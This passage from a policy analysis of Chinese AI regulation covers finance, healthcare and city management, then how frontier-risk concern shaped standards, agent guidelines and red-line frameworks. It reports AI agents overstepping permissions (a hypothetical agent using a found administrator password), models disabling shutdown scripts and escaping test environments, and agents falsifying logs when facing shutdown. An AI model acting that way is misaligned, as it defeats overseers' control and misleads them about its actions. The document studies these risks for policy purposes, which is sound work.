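In 2018, the People's Bank of China, the central bank, and other regulators issued opinions on asset management that mention herd behaviour caused by similar algorithms. A firm that uses AI to manage investments has to report its model's main parameters and the main logic of its asset allocation to the regulator. If flaws in the model threaten market stability, the firm must intervene manually to adjust or stop the system. No AI-driven crash in China had prompted these rules, so expert concern is the most likely explanation. The opinions cover only asset management, but herding could also happen among banks that buy the same credit model or investors who ask the same chatbot what to sell.

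Algorithmic trading is a better example of an incident influencing the rules. On 19 February 2024 Lingjun, a large quantitative fund, sold about 2.57 billion yuan of shares by computer within a minute of the market opening, and prices fell sharply. The Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges suspended its trading for three days. In May the China Securities Regulatory Commission issued rules on programme trading, which took effect on 8 October 2024. Traders must report their accounts and strategies before they start, exchanges monitor them for abnormal orders, and the fastest traders face stricter supervision and may pay higher fees.

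But the exchanges had already introduced a reporting system in the autumn of 2023, so the Lingjun affair probably sped up a policy that was under way. The provisions are also more about speed and volume than intelligence. They cover any order that a computer generates automatically, even with a very simple program. They would not cover a sophisticated AI that advises a human trader, who then places the order.

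Fraud is the financial risk that ordinary people are most likely to face. CAICT's 2024 report on AI risk governance cites a deepfake case in Hong Kong that February involving HK$200 million (about $26 million). It also repeats a security company's figure that deepfake fraud rose by 3,000% in 2023. A company that sells protection has an interest in a high figure, and a large percentage increase from a very low base can still mean few cases. The Hong Kong case is more convincing, though it happened outside mainland regulators' jurisdiction.

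On the mainland, the Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law has required banks since December 2022 to watch for suspicious accounts and payments. It applies whether or not the criminal used AI, which is sensible because the victim loses the money either way. The law is weaker when a deepfake persuades the real customer to make the transfer, because the customer passes the bank's identity check and only the size or destination of the payment can look suspicious.

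In 2021 the central bank also published a standard for evaluating the security, accuracy and explainability of AI algorithms in finance, but it is only a recommendation. The binding financial rules therefore concern loans, trades and accounts, which regulators were already watching before AI.

### Healthcare

Li, Qi and Fang chose clinical assistance as the test case for their risk framework because a wrong diagnosis can kill someone, and a death can't be reversed the way a bank can reverse a mistaken refusal. They describe their judgements as qualitative and exploratory, and they did not measure how often AI misdiagnoses patients. Their most useful contribution is the distinction between formal and informal use.

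Formal use of AI in healthcare means that a regulator has approved the software as a medical device and a hospital has installed it. This is reportedly still limited for generative AI, because its answers are open-ended and don't fit the existing device categories. Informal use means that a doctor opens an ordinary chatbot. A considerable proportion of clinicians reportedly already do this to write records, search the literature or even get ideas for a diagnosis. Nobody checks the quality of the chatbot's answers, and the hospital may not know that doctors are using it.

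The 2022 rules on supervising online consultations, issued by the National Health Commission and the traditional medicine administration, forbid using AI to stand in for a doctor or to generate prescriptions automatically. The doctor who sees the patient has to write the prescription. The rules are officially a trial version, but online hospitals have to follow them. The prescription ban is the bluntest restriction in any of the four areas because it prohibits a use outright instead of asking somebody to manage it.

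Even so, the ban's effect depends heavily on how carefully doctors check the AI's work. Suppose an AI assistant drafts 1,000 prescriptions and gets 20 wrong. A careful doctor who catches 90% of the mistakes lets two through, while a tired doctor who has come to trust the assistant and catches half lets ten through. Both have signed every prescription, and an inspector can easily verify the signatures but not whether the doctor was paying attention. Li, Qi and Fang expect doctors to become less careful because people stop checking a system that is usually right, and because its fluent, confident answers make it sound like an expert.

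The signature partly settles who is responsible. Under the Civil Code, a hospital must compensate a patient who is harmed through its fault or its staff's fault. If a defective medical device caused the harm, the patient can claim from either the manufacturer or the hospital. The device rule works for approved diagnostic software but works badly for a general chatbot that a doctor consulted privately, because nobody registered the chatbot as a medical device and its developer probably told users not to rely on it for medical advice. The doctor and the hospital are then likely to bear all the responsibility. Li, Qi and Fang list accident liability among the questions that still lack clear rules, along with informed consent, patient data and the limits of permitted use.

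Meanwhile, the health authorities are under orders to expand the use of AI. In late 2025 the National Health Commission and four other bodies published a plan that aims to bring AI assistance to almost all primary care by 2030. The plan keeps AI as an assistant, so it doesn't contradict the prescription rule. But the safeguard is weakest in village clinics, where the plan could help most, because doctors with little training have more to gain from the assistant and are less able to tell when it is wrong.

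Li, Qi and Fang suggest that if the authorities make approval easier, formal use could grow quickly and merge with informal use. If AI instead causes serious misdiagnoses that attract public attention, they suggest, regulators might tighten the rules and patients might lose trust even in tools that work. Both seem plausible, and the second would resemble the way anger over the treatment of delivery riders changed the rules on algorithms.

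### City management

Yao and Qiu (2025) argue in *The Development and Application of AI Technology* that the rapid spread of AI in healthcare, elder care and city management is straining employment, social governance and ethics, and that technical safety measures alone will not fix this. But city management involves very different machines, and the government deals with each separately.

Facial recognition has the firmest national rule. People fear that their facial data, which they cannot change like a password, will be stolen or misused, and that they will have no way to refuse face scans. In 2019 Guo Bing, a law lecturer, sued a Hangzhou safari park that had started requiring annual pass holders to scan their faces. In 2020 a court ordered the park to delete his facial data and pay him 1,038 yuan. The Supreme People's Court issued guidance on such cases in 2021, and the Personal Information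 Protection Law took effect that November.

The CAC and the Ministry of Public Security then issued binding measures on facial recognition, which took effect on 1 June 2025. An organisation may not make face scans the only option if another method would serve the same purpose, unless the state has provided otherwise. Facial recognition cameras in public places must be necessary for public safety and have clear signs. Organisations that store the facial data of at least 100,000 people must file with the authorities.

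These measures would have helped Guo, who only wanted another way into the park. They do much less for people who object to police cameras, because "public safety" is a broad term and the ministry that runs the police helped write the rule. Lao Dongyan's complaint about face scans in the Beijing subway was partly about this kind of surveillance. The measures also don't apply to research or algorithm training.

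The fear with driverless vehicles is that one will crash without anyone in the car being able to prevent it, and that people will then dispute who was responsible. City legislatures have taken the lead in regulating these vehicles. Shenzhen's 2022 rules hold the driver liable first, or the vehicle's owner or manager if there is no driver. Whoever is held liable can then claim compensation from the manufacturer if the vehicle was defective. Beijing's regulations took effect on 1 April 2025. Both sets of rules are binding, but only within their own city.

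A crash involving a car with a driver changed the public argument. On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 in assisted-driving mode reached a stretch of expressway in Anhui province that was closed for roadworks, then hit a concrete barrier, killing three people. The car had been travelling at 116 km/h and, by Xiaomi's account, was still doing about 97 km/h shortly before impact. The driver had taken over very late. On 16 April the industry ministry summoned carmakers and told them to test such systems properly and stop exaggerating what they could do.

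Beijing's city legislature had passed its regulations three months before the crash, and the industry ministry had already tightened its supervision of driver-assistance software in February. As with Lingjun, the incident added urgency to work officials had already begun. It probably had more influence on advertising than on the rules for driverless taxis.

A large language model used by a local government could generate a false benefit rule, and thousands of callers could be told that they don't qualify. Officials could also paste confidential documents into it. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, local governments rushed to install its models. Futian, a district of Shenzhen, announced 70 "AI employees" that February and assigned each one a human guardian who is responsible for its work.

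The CAC and the national planning agency published guidance on such models in October 2025. They limit the models to assisting officials, ask officials to review the output and guard against hallucinations, and forbid entering state secrets. They also say counties should normally reuse models from higher levels of government instead of building their own. Reuse saves money and makes supervision easier, but one mistake can spread to every county that uses the model. The guidance gives callers no new right to have wrong answers corrected. It isn't legally binding, though county officials have good reason to follow what two powerful agencies recommend.

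### What the rules follow

The table lists the main documents and shows whether each is binding. Chinese government documents called "opinions" can be hard to classify, because officials treat them as orders even when companies cannot be punished for ignoring them.

| Area | Document | Who answers for the AI | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Labour Contract Law (2008) | Employer | Binding |
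| Jobs | State Council guidelines (October 2026) | Mostly local officials | Guidance; companies only "encouraged" |
| Finance | Internet loan measures (2020) | Bank | Binding |
| Finance | Asset management opinions (2018) | Investment firm | Binding in practice on regulated firms |
| Finance | Programme trading provisions (October 2024) | Trader and broker | Binding |
| Finance | Central bank's algorithm standard (2021) | Financial firm | Recommended |
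| Healthcare | Online consultation rules (2022) | Doctor and online hospital | Binding, issued as a trial |
| Healthcare | AI plan for healthcare (2025) | Health officials | Policy plan |
| City management | Facial recognition measures (June 2025) | Organisation that uses the scans | Binding |
| City management | Shenzhen and Beijing vehicle rules (2022, 2025) | Driver, owner or operator | Binding within each city |
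| City management | Guidance on models in government (October 2025) | Government department | Guidance |

Incidents seem to affect when regulators issue rules more than whether they do. Regulators were already working on programme trading before the Lingjun incident and on driver assistance before the Xiaomi crash. Guo Bing's lawsuit is the incident most likely to have prompted new rules, but the facial recognition measures came almost six years after his complaint, and many other people had complained in the meantime.

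Expert advice is the best explanation for the 2018 warning about similar algorithms, since no disaster in China had prompted it. The influence of experts is harder to trace elsewhere. Ma Yide made his proposal on jobs after the leadership had already decided, and Li, Qi and Fang wrote about gaps in medical rules that the authorities had not yet filled.

The government's push to adopt AI best explains the newest documents. The October 2025 guidance covers how local governments should use language models, and the October 2026 guidelines cover how officials should introduce AI without mass unemployment. The government had decided to adopt AI before it issued either document. Its concern about harm can still be sincere, since a government that wants AI everywhere by 2030 has a strong interest in avoiding angry workers and chatbots that misinform the public. But rules written to support adoption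 are unlikely to include measures that would let people refuse AI. The prescription ban is the clearest exception, and it predates the AI+ initiative by more than three years.

Rules also seem to be stricter where harm is easier to trace. A prescription carries a signature, a share order comes from an account and a face scan comes from a particular camera, so a regulator knows whom to punish. Nobody can identify the graduate who would otherwise have been hired, or single out one of ten funds as the cause of a crash they all took part in. The rules on these harms are weaker, even though the harms could be larger.

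Oversight of AI in all four areas belongs mainly to the bodies that already ran them. CAICT's 2024 report says that uses of AI that affect life, health or public safety should go through filing, safety assessment and ethics review, but each sector's regulator has to turn this into rules a hospital or carmaker can follow. The Framework's system of grading risks by setting, intelligence and scale relies on the same bodies. This arrangement makes sense because a health official knows what a dangerous dose is and a securities regulator can recognise a suspicious burst of orders.

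Under this arrangement, however, regulators can miss a flaw that affects several sectors. Suppose a bank, a hospital and a city hotline all build their services on one open model, and that model handles people with rare surnames badly. The bank refuses a few loans, the hospital mixes up a few records and the hotline loses a few applications. Each regulator sees a minor problem in its own sector and has no reason to look for a common cause. Li, Qi and Fang warn about this kind of shared flaw in critical sectors.

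A general AI law could make one body responsible for comparing what regulators in different sectors learn about AI. *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls* (Zhang, 2026) reports that, as AI disputes multiplied in the courts, the State Council said in May 2026 that it was working on "comprehensive legislation". Such a law could also specify whether a company must retrain the people it replaces, and who pays when a doctor's chatbot is wrong. Until then, judges will keep deciding these questions case by case, under laws written for other problems.

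## What has concern about future AI changed in policy?

Concern about future AI has changed Chinese standards, official guidance and, since the autumn of 2026, the way some companies release their models. It has changed the law very little. No Chinese law requires developers to test whether a model would deceive people or resist shutdown, and nobody has an express legal power to stop a company from training a dangerous model.

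### From words to instruments

In *AI Policy in China*, a 2025 talk on Concordia AI's research, Ng sorts the country's AI policy into layers, from binding regulations down to voluntary standards. The layers matter because Chinese officials use the same few phrases about human control in all of them. A promise in a speech is not binding, a company can break a pledge without a penalty, and a standard has little force until a law or an approval process relies on it.

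The language of human control dates back to at least September 2021, when an expert committee that advised the science ministry published ethical norms for AI. Under the norms, which carried no penalties, people should be free to stop an AI system at any time and AI should always remain under human control. Xi used almost the same words in July 2026, so his wording alone doesn't show that he had a new worry.

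CnAISDA, the network that represents China in talks with foreign AI safety institutes, launched in February 2025. MIRI dates its founding to June, but June is when Singer and colleagues published their study of the network. Concordia AI reported that in July 2025 the network hosted the first plenary on AI safety at the World AI Conference. CnAISDA gives worried scientists a platform and foreigners someone to talk to, but it has no power over companies.

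The legislature then added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The clause, which took effect in January 2026, supports AI research and calls for better ethical norms and risk monitoring. AI Safety in China found no new legal requirements in it.

Standards work has moved further. TC260 set up an AI Safety Working Group on 20 March 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Before that, a group that also covered quantum computing handled most AI safety standards. On 4 April TC260 named six priorities for the year: grading AI applications by risk, measuring the maturity of companies' security, human-like services, agents, guardrails, and data protection. Agents and guardrails are somewhat relevant to loss of control, but none of the six priorities explicitly mentions frontier risks.

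TC260 also published a 90-page report on agents that lists 11 threats and proposes eight standards, six of them for the next year or two. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes most of the threats as near-term, such as data leaks and failures that spread from one system to another. TC260's report also proposes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

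The ethics measures that the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued on 2 April 2026 are the closest thing to a binding check on research. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees that review AI projects before work begins, and some high-risk projects need a further round of expert review. The measures cover work that the chatbot rules do not, because those rules apply only to services offered to the public. Their weakness is that a committee approving a project cannot know what the model will be able to do months later.

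| Date | Step | Kind | New duty on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Ethical norms on human control | Statement | None |
| December 2024 | Safety pledge by 17 companies | Voluntary commitment | Only what they promised |
| February 2025 | CnAISDA | Institution without legal powers | None |
| January 2026 | AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law | Law | None |
| February 2026 | Pledge on agents by 13 companies | Voluntary commitment | Only what they promised |
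| March 2026 | TC260's AI Safety Working Group | Standards body | None until it issues standards and regulators use them |
| April 2026 | Ethics review measures | Binding rule | Review certain projects before they start |
| May 2026 | Guidelines on agents | Official guidance | Few directly |

### What the agent guidelines ask for

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the national planning agency and the industry ministry issued "implementation opinions" on AI agents, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* gives in English. The three agencies ask for the following:

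- Developers and officials should separate the decisions that only the user may make, those an agent may make with the user's permission, and those it may make alone. Users keep the right to know what an agent decides by itself and the final say over it. The agent must stay within its permissions.
- Agents should have built-in rules and guardrails, and in important settings there should be records that let people trace what an agent did.
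- Researchers should work on protection against poisoned data, privacy leaks, tampering, software flaws and "loss of operational control", and on ways to test agents for security.
- In sensitive sectors, the CAC and the sector's regulator decide where agents may operate, and can use filing, testing and product recalls. For office work and entertainment, companies mostly assess themselves.

Suppose an office worker tells an agent to delete old drafts from a shared drive. The agent finds the folder locked, discovers an administrator's password in another file and uses it. The worker authorised the deletion but not the use of the password, so the agent has exceeded its permissions. A developer who followed the guidelines would have tools to notice this, block it and restore the files. The guidelines set no penalty for a developer who lacks these tools.

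The Reuters report in The Straits Times overstates the guidelines when it says they "require" developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. The passage comes under technical development, among plans for better software tools, and much of the rest of the guidelines asks people to "study", "explore" or "encourage" something. The guidelines could still lead to binding duties, for example through their promise to support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security. A company would then have to comply if its agent worked in a hospital, but the standards would not cover a far more capable agent that stayed inside a laboratory.

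In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official calls the guidelines a concrete measure for carrying out the AI+ initiative and repeats its 70% adoption target. The official lists the risks as privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and behavioural loss of control (行为失控). Here, "loss of control" mostly means that an agent does something its user didn't want, as in the password example. This is a present risk, though the same behaviour in a much more capable agent would be a future one.

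Geopolitechs sums up the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way", and reports that many Chinese experts find American fears about agents overstated. They argue that an agent needs "unlimited resources and unlimited permissions" to gather money and computing power for itself, and that people can cap its computing quota, credit and access, or shut it down. This is a good answer for most agents today, because an agent without a payment account cannot rent servers, but it assumes that the caps hold. Version 3.0 of the Framework lists models that disabled shutdown scripts and broke out of test environments, so the disagreement is about whether engineers can keep building limits that a more capable agent won't get around.

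### Yellow lines and red lines

In 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risk. It addresses when to start preparing for a danger that hasn't arrived, a question CAICT's ranking left open. The laboratory has used the framework to test for seven kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, AI research that escapes human control, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

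Each risk has two thresholds. The red line marks a danger that nobody should tolerate, and the yellow line is an early warning before it. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, where the developer can release it normally and keep monitoring it. Between the lines, the developer should add safeguards and restrict the release. Past the red line, the developer should suspend development, release or both.

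For self-replication, an agent that failed to copy itself to another server in 50 attempts might be green, and one that succeeded 30 times in a closed test might be yellow (these numbers are invented). The developer would cut the yellow agent's permissions before letting customers use it. An agent that copied itself to outside servers without instructions, and whose copies engineers couldn't delete, would be well into the red zone. The scheme works only if models pass through the yellow zone slowly enough for people to react. The CAC's experts seem unsure that they will, because version 2.0 of the Framework warned of a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence.

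The laboratory's first round of tests, in 2025, rated every recent model green or yellow, meaning that none had crossed a red line. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the analysis in February 2026 because models' general abilities were changing quickly. The laboratory can tell companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek that a model has crossed a line, but it has no power to make them stop.

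### What companies have done about it

At first, pledges changed little that outsiders could see. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes Chinese developers' record using an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 3.6% of the releases, or about 31, came with a published safety report. The analysis probably counts a small translation model the same as a flagship model, so the percentage may exaggerate the neglect, but 31 reports in nearly six years is still very few.

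Several companies did more that autumn. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model with outside evaluations of frontier risks, the first from a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek commissioned a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. Zhipu carried out security reviews and released the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages. Alibaba kept its more powerful model closed, though it could also have done that to make money. These steps are better evidence of concern than signing a pledge, because critics can check a published outside evaluation.

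American companies do not set a high standard here. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave no company a grade above C- for existential safety, and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause.

Moonshot went further than publishing a report and gave up some performance for safety, removing cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The earlier model had scored 33%, so the filtering removed about a sixth of the 57.5-percentage-point gain the new model would otherwise have made. The released model is still far better at hacking than the earlier one.

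Moonshot also cannot withdraw the model. Raschka (2026) notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the weights became public on 4 November, and anyone with enough skill and computing power could train the missing material back in. The filtering mainly guards against criminals, but it might also slightly reduce the risk of loss of control, since a model that is worse at hacking is less likely to break out of a test environment.

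### Misuse and loss of control are diverging

Concordia AI tests leading Chinese and foreign models and gives each a risk index that combines how capable it is in a dangerous area with how well its safeguards work. In the first report, *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* (2025), the highest index on record had risen over the previous year by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risks. The indices for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low throughout.

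In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform in July, so changes in the tests may explain some of the increase.

Risk can grow even when safeguards get no worse, because models become more capable. Suppose a model's ability to act without supervision rises from 20 to 60 on some scale between two years, and its safeguards fail half the time in both. A simple index that multiplies ability by failure rate would rise from 10 to 30.

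The two trends probably diverge because refusals are much easier to train. A developer can teach a model to turn down a request for malicious code, and China's standard for public chatbots requires companies to measure refusals. Refusals don't help when the request is harmless but the model carries it out in a dangerous way. Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile gave agents tasks that they could complete only by doing something malicious. Eight of the ten models misbehaved more than 65% of the time, and better reasoning did not reduce the rate. Some falsified logs when shutdown seemed possible. These were contrived dilemmas, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, but a test of refusals would miss this behaviour.

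### Three gaps

#### A comprehensive AI law

China still has no national AI law. The State Council promised a draft in 2023, but its later legislative plans used vaguer wording. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* summarizes an argument by Zhang Linghan, the lead author of a scholars' draft of the law, that the approach was "evolving, not stalling". She argued that officials may update many existing laws, such as the road traffic law, before or instead of passing a single AI law.

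Throughout 2026, Chinese officials have called for faster work on AI legislation. The State Council's plan for the year called for faster progress, according to China Policy's *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. On 31 July, a spokesman for the national planning agency promised to speed up work on the AI law, IT之家 reported. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the same agency, promised to accelerate "basic and comprehensive" legislation and safety standards for AI's whole life cycle. Caixin, which reported the promise, quoted no target date. Thorbecke writes of legislation that would cover the full life cycle, but in Caixin's account Wang used that phrase for the standards and ethical guidelines. The difference matters because a law covering the full life cycle could bind developers during training, before a model is released.

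Two articles in state media in April 2026 argued against the officials' position. They said that a unified law was inadvisable or that conditions were "not ripe" for one, because it would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology.

Scholars disagree about how much an AI law should cover. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants developers of large general-purpose models and agents to monitor and prevent catastrophes that start with a technical loss of control. Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law want rules on emergency response and on who is responsible for extreme risks. A Nanjing University draft is only 13 pages long and mostly defines high-risk AI by its use, such as in hiring or healthcare, although it also counts some capabilities that could cause systemic risk. If the government passed a law close to the Nanjing draft, it might barely change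 how China regulates frontier models.

#### Compulsory frontier testing

CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, from February 2026, added tests for deception, self-awareness, loss of control and dangerous misuse. This was a real change, since three months earlier CAICT had ranked loss of control over AGI as a medium-low priority. But ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* explains that CAICT invites companies to register for its assessments. The test categories CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 also covered only part of the benchmark, and its first results of the year were about agents on phones and other devices.

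Chinese standards let developers hire outside assessors, but Reuters found that Beijing had not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic advocates. Nobody systematically tracks where open models go after release. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, law scholars at Tongji University, have proposed a permanent risk assessment centre for open-source AI. They don't think open models urgently need regulation yet, but say a jump in capability could quickly change that.

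#### A power to halt development

Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed a legal power to halt AI development. This remains a proposal at the end of 2026. Regulators can suspend a public chatbot, but the 2023 rules would not cover a model that began to disable its monitoring during training.

China may not need such a law, because the state can already stop companies when it wants to. In April 2026, an investment review office blocked a foreign purchase of Manus, which makes AI agents, and ordered the two sides to undo the deal. An official frightened enough of a model could presumably find some legal ground for stopping its developer.

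The harder problem for ministers is learning that a training run is dangerous in time to stop it, because the developer has little reason to tell them. A good law would therefore require developers to report certain test results, and it would name the body that receives them and define what triggers a halt. The laboratory's red lines could be a first draft of the trigger. A clear legal power would also help a local official who would otherwise hesitate to shut down a company that Beijing has just praised.

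### How experts reach policymakers

Concern about future AI reaches policy most directly through briefings to the leadership. Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo in April 2025, and Xi called at that session for systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The CAC quoted Xi when it explained the agent guidelines a year later, so the link between the meeting and the guidelines is unusually easy to trace. It is unknown whether Zheng's briefing influenced what Xi said.

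Advisory posts affect policy more slowly but last longer. Xue Lan advises the State Council and warns about runaway AI self-improvement, but outsiders cannot see which of his recommendations ministers follow.

Standards committees provide the best record. Zhou Bowen runs Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has drawn red lines for AI, and he now helps write national standards as chair of TC260's new working group. His vice-chairs come from the national computer emergency team, a police research institute, a centre that evaluates information security, and CAICT. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". The priorities TC260 published four days later included no item on frontier risks. That list was probably finished before he could affect it, so the next one will better show how much influence he has.

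Concordia AI has also joined the working group. It helped write the laboratory's framework, it tests the models, and its newsletter is the source of much of what foreigners know about these developments. Its reporting is careful and often critical, but it has a stake in the subject being seen as important, so more independent sources would help.

Journalists and ordinary users have influence too. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) traced China's earlier AI rules to academics, officials and journalists. Future risks should be harder to publicise because they have no victims to interview, but the popularity of the AI agent OpenClaw partly made up for this. As people rushed to install it in early 2026, the Ministry of State Security published a "safe lobster farming manual" (the lobster is OpenClaw's nickname), and the phrase drew more than a million views on Rednote. The security agencies' warnings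 were about present dangers, such as leaked data and hidden instructions on web pages, but they made control over agents a national subject, which scientists' speeches had not done.

Once a warning gets through, it is unclear who should act on it. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) finds that neither China nor the United States has an institution with both the skill to test models and authority over national security.

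### Is the concern sincere?

MIRI believes that China is willing to cooperate on the dangers of AI. Its memo quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who told the 2025 Davos meeting that reckless competition could end in a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. It also quotes China's UN ambassador, who said in 2023 that people must be able to press a stop button. But nearly all the official statements in the memo come from speeches to foreigners or from international declarations, which is also what we would expect if the concern were only for show.

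Sheehan and Singer (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) have better evidence that expert concern is affecting policy, because they find that a technical document, version 2.0 of the Framework, discusses catastrophic risks in more depth than before.

China Media Project warns against assuming that both sides mean the same thing by safety. It supports talks on catastrophic risks, but argues that the Party's political goals limit what Chinese companies and scientists can do. It also argues that parts of the state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* similarly stresses the political controls on generative AI as China's influence on global rules grows.

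A more cynical view is that the texts mainly serve diplomacy. On this view, talk of human control makes China look responsible to developing countries without constraining Chinese developers as they catch up.

Documents that foreigners rarely read are the best test of the diplomatic explanation. If diplomacy were the only reason for raising loss of control, the topic should appear in speeches and at the UN but fade from technical work at home. It appears in CAICT's benchmark and, less directly, in TC260's report on agents, both of which have little diplomatic use. Meanwhile, a Chinese white paper on arms control, which is better suited to diplomacy, mentioned AI's dangers in relation to chemicals but not biological weapons or cyberattacks, as AI Safety in China noted. Diplomacy may well explain why Xi chose Shanghai's international conference for his remarks, but it doesn't explain why the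 benchmark covers loss of control.

China Media Project's content-control explanation is right about the compulsory tests for chatbots, which cover only what a model says. It is much less convincing for voluntary work, which includes testing whether a model deceives its evaluators, because such a test has little to do with censorship. So "AI *anquan*" usually refers primarily to content in a binding rule, but often does not in a 2026 agent standard.

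The claim that experts changed policy depends on timing, because misbehaving agents alone could have led to the same documents. Version 2.0 of the Framework made preventing loss of control a principle in September 2025, before the OpenClaw rush. CAICT released its frontier tests only five days after the first official warning about OpenClaw, too soon to have designed them in response. The agent guidelines came three months after that warning, which probably explains some of their urgency. Experts therefore seem to have put the subject on the policy agenda, and incidents seem to have made it a higher priority.

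Thorbecke suggests that the concern is worth taking seriously even without trusting anyone's good intentions, because Beijing is obsessed with control and has little incentive to let autonomous machines threaten the Party's grip on power. Sincere concern about safety and the desire for political control therefore partly overlap.

The evidence is weakest that China has given anything up because of concern about future AI. No Chinese regulator is publicly known to have delayed a model because it might escape control, and Moonshot's filtering was the company's own decision. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) could not tell whether discussion of export controls, which could be such a sacrifice, came from worry about misaligned AI or about foreigners acquiring Chinese technology. The same contributor suggested watching whether Xi's speech leads to more technical safety research or only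 to tighter control of the industry. Concordia AI's database already held more than 700 Chinese technical safety papers by November 2025, before the speech, so the sign of a change would be more money and staff for work on loss of control in particular.
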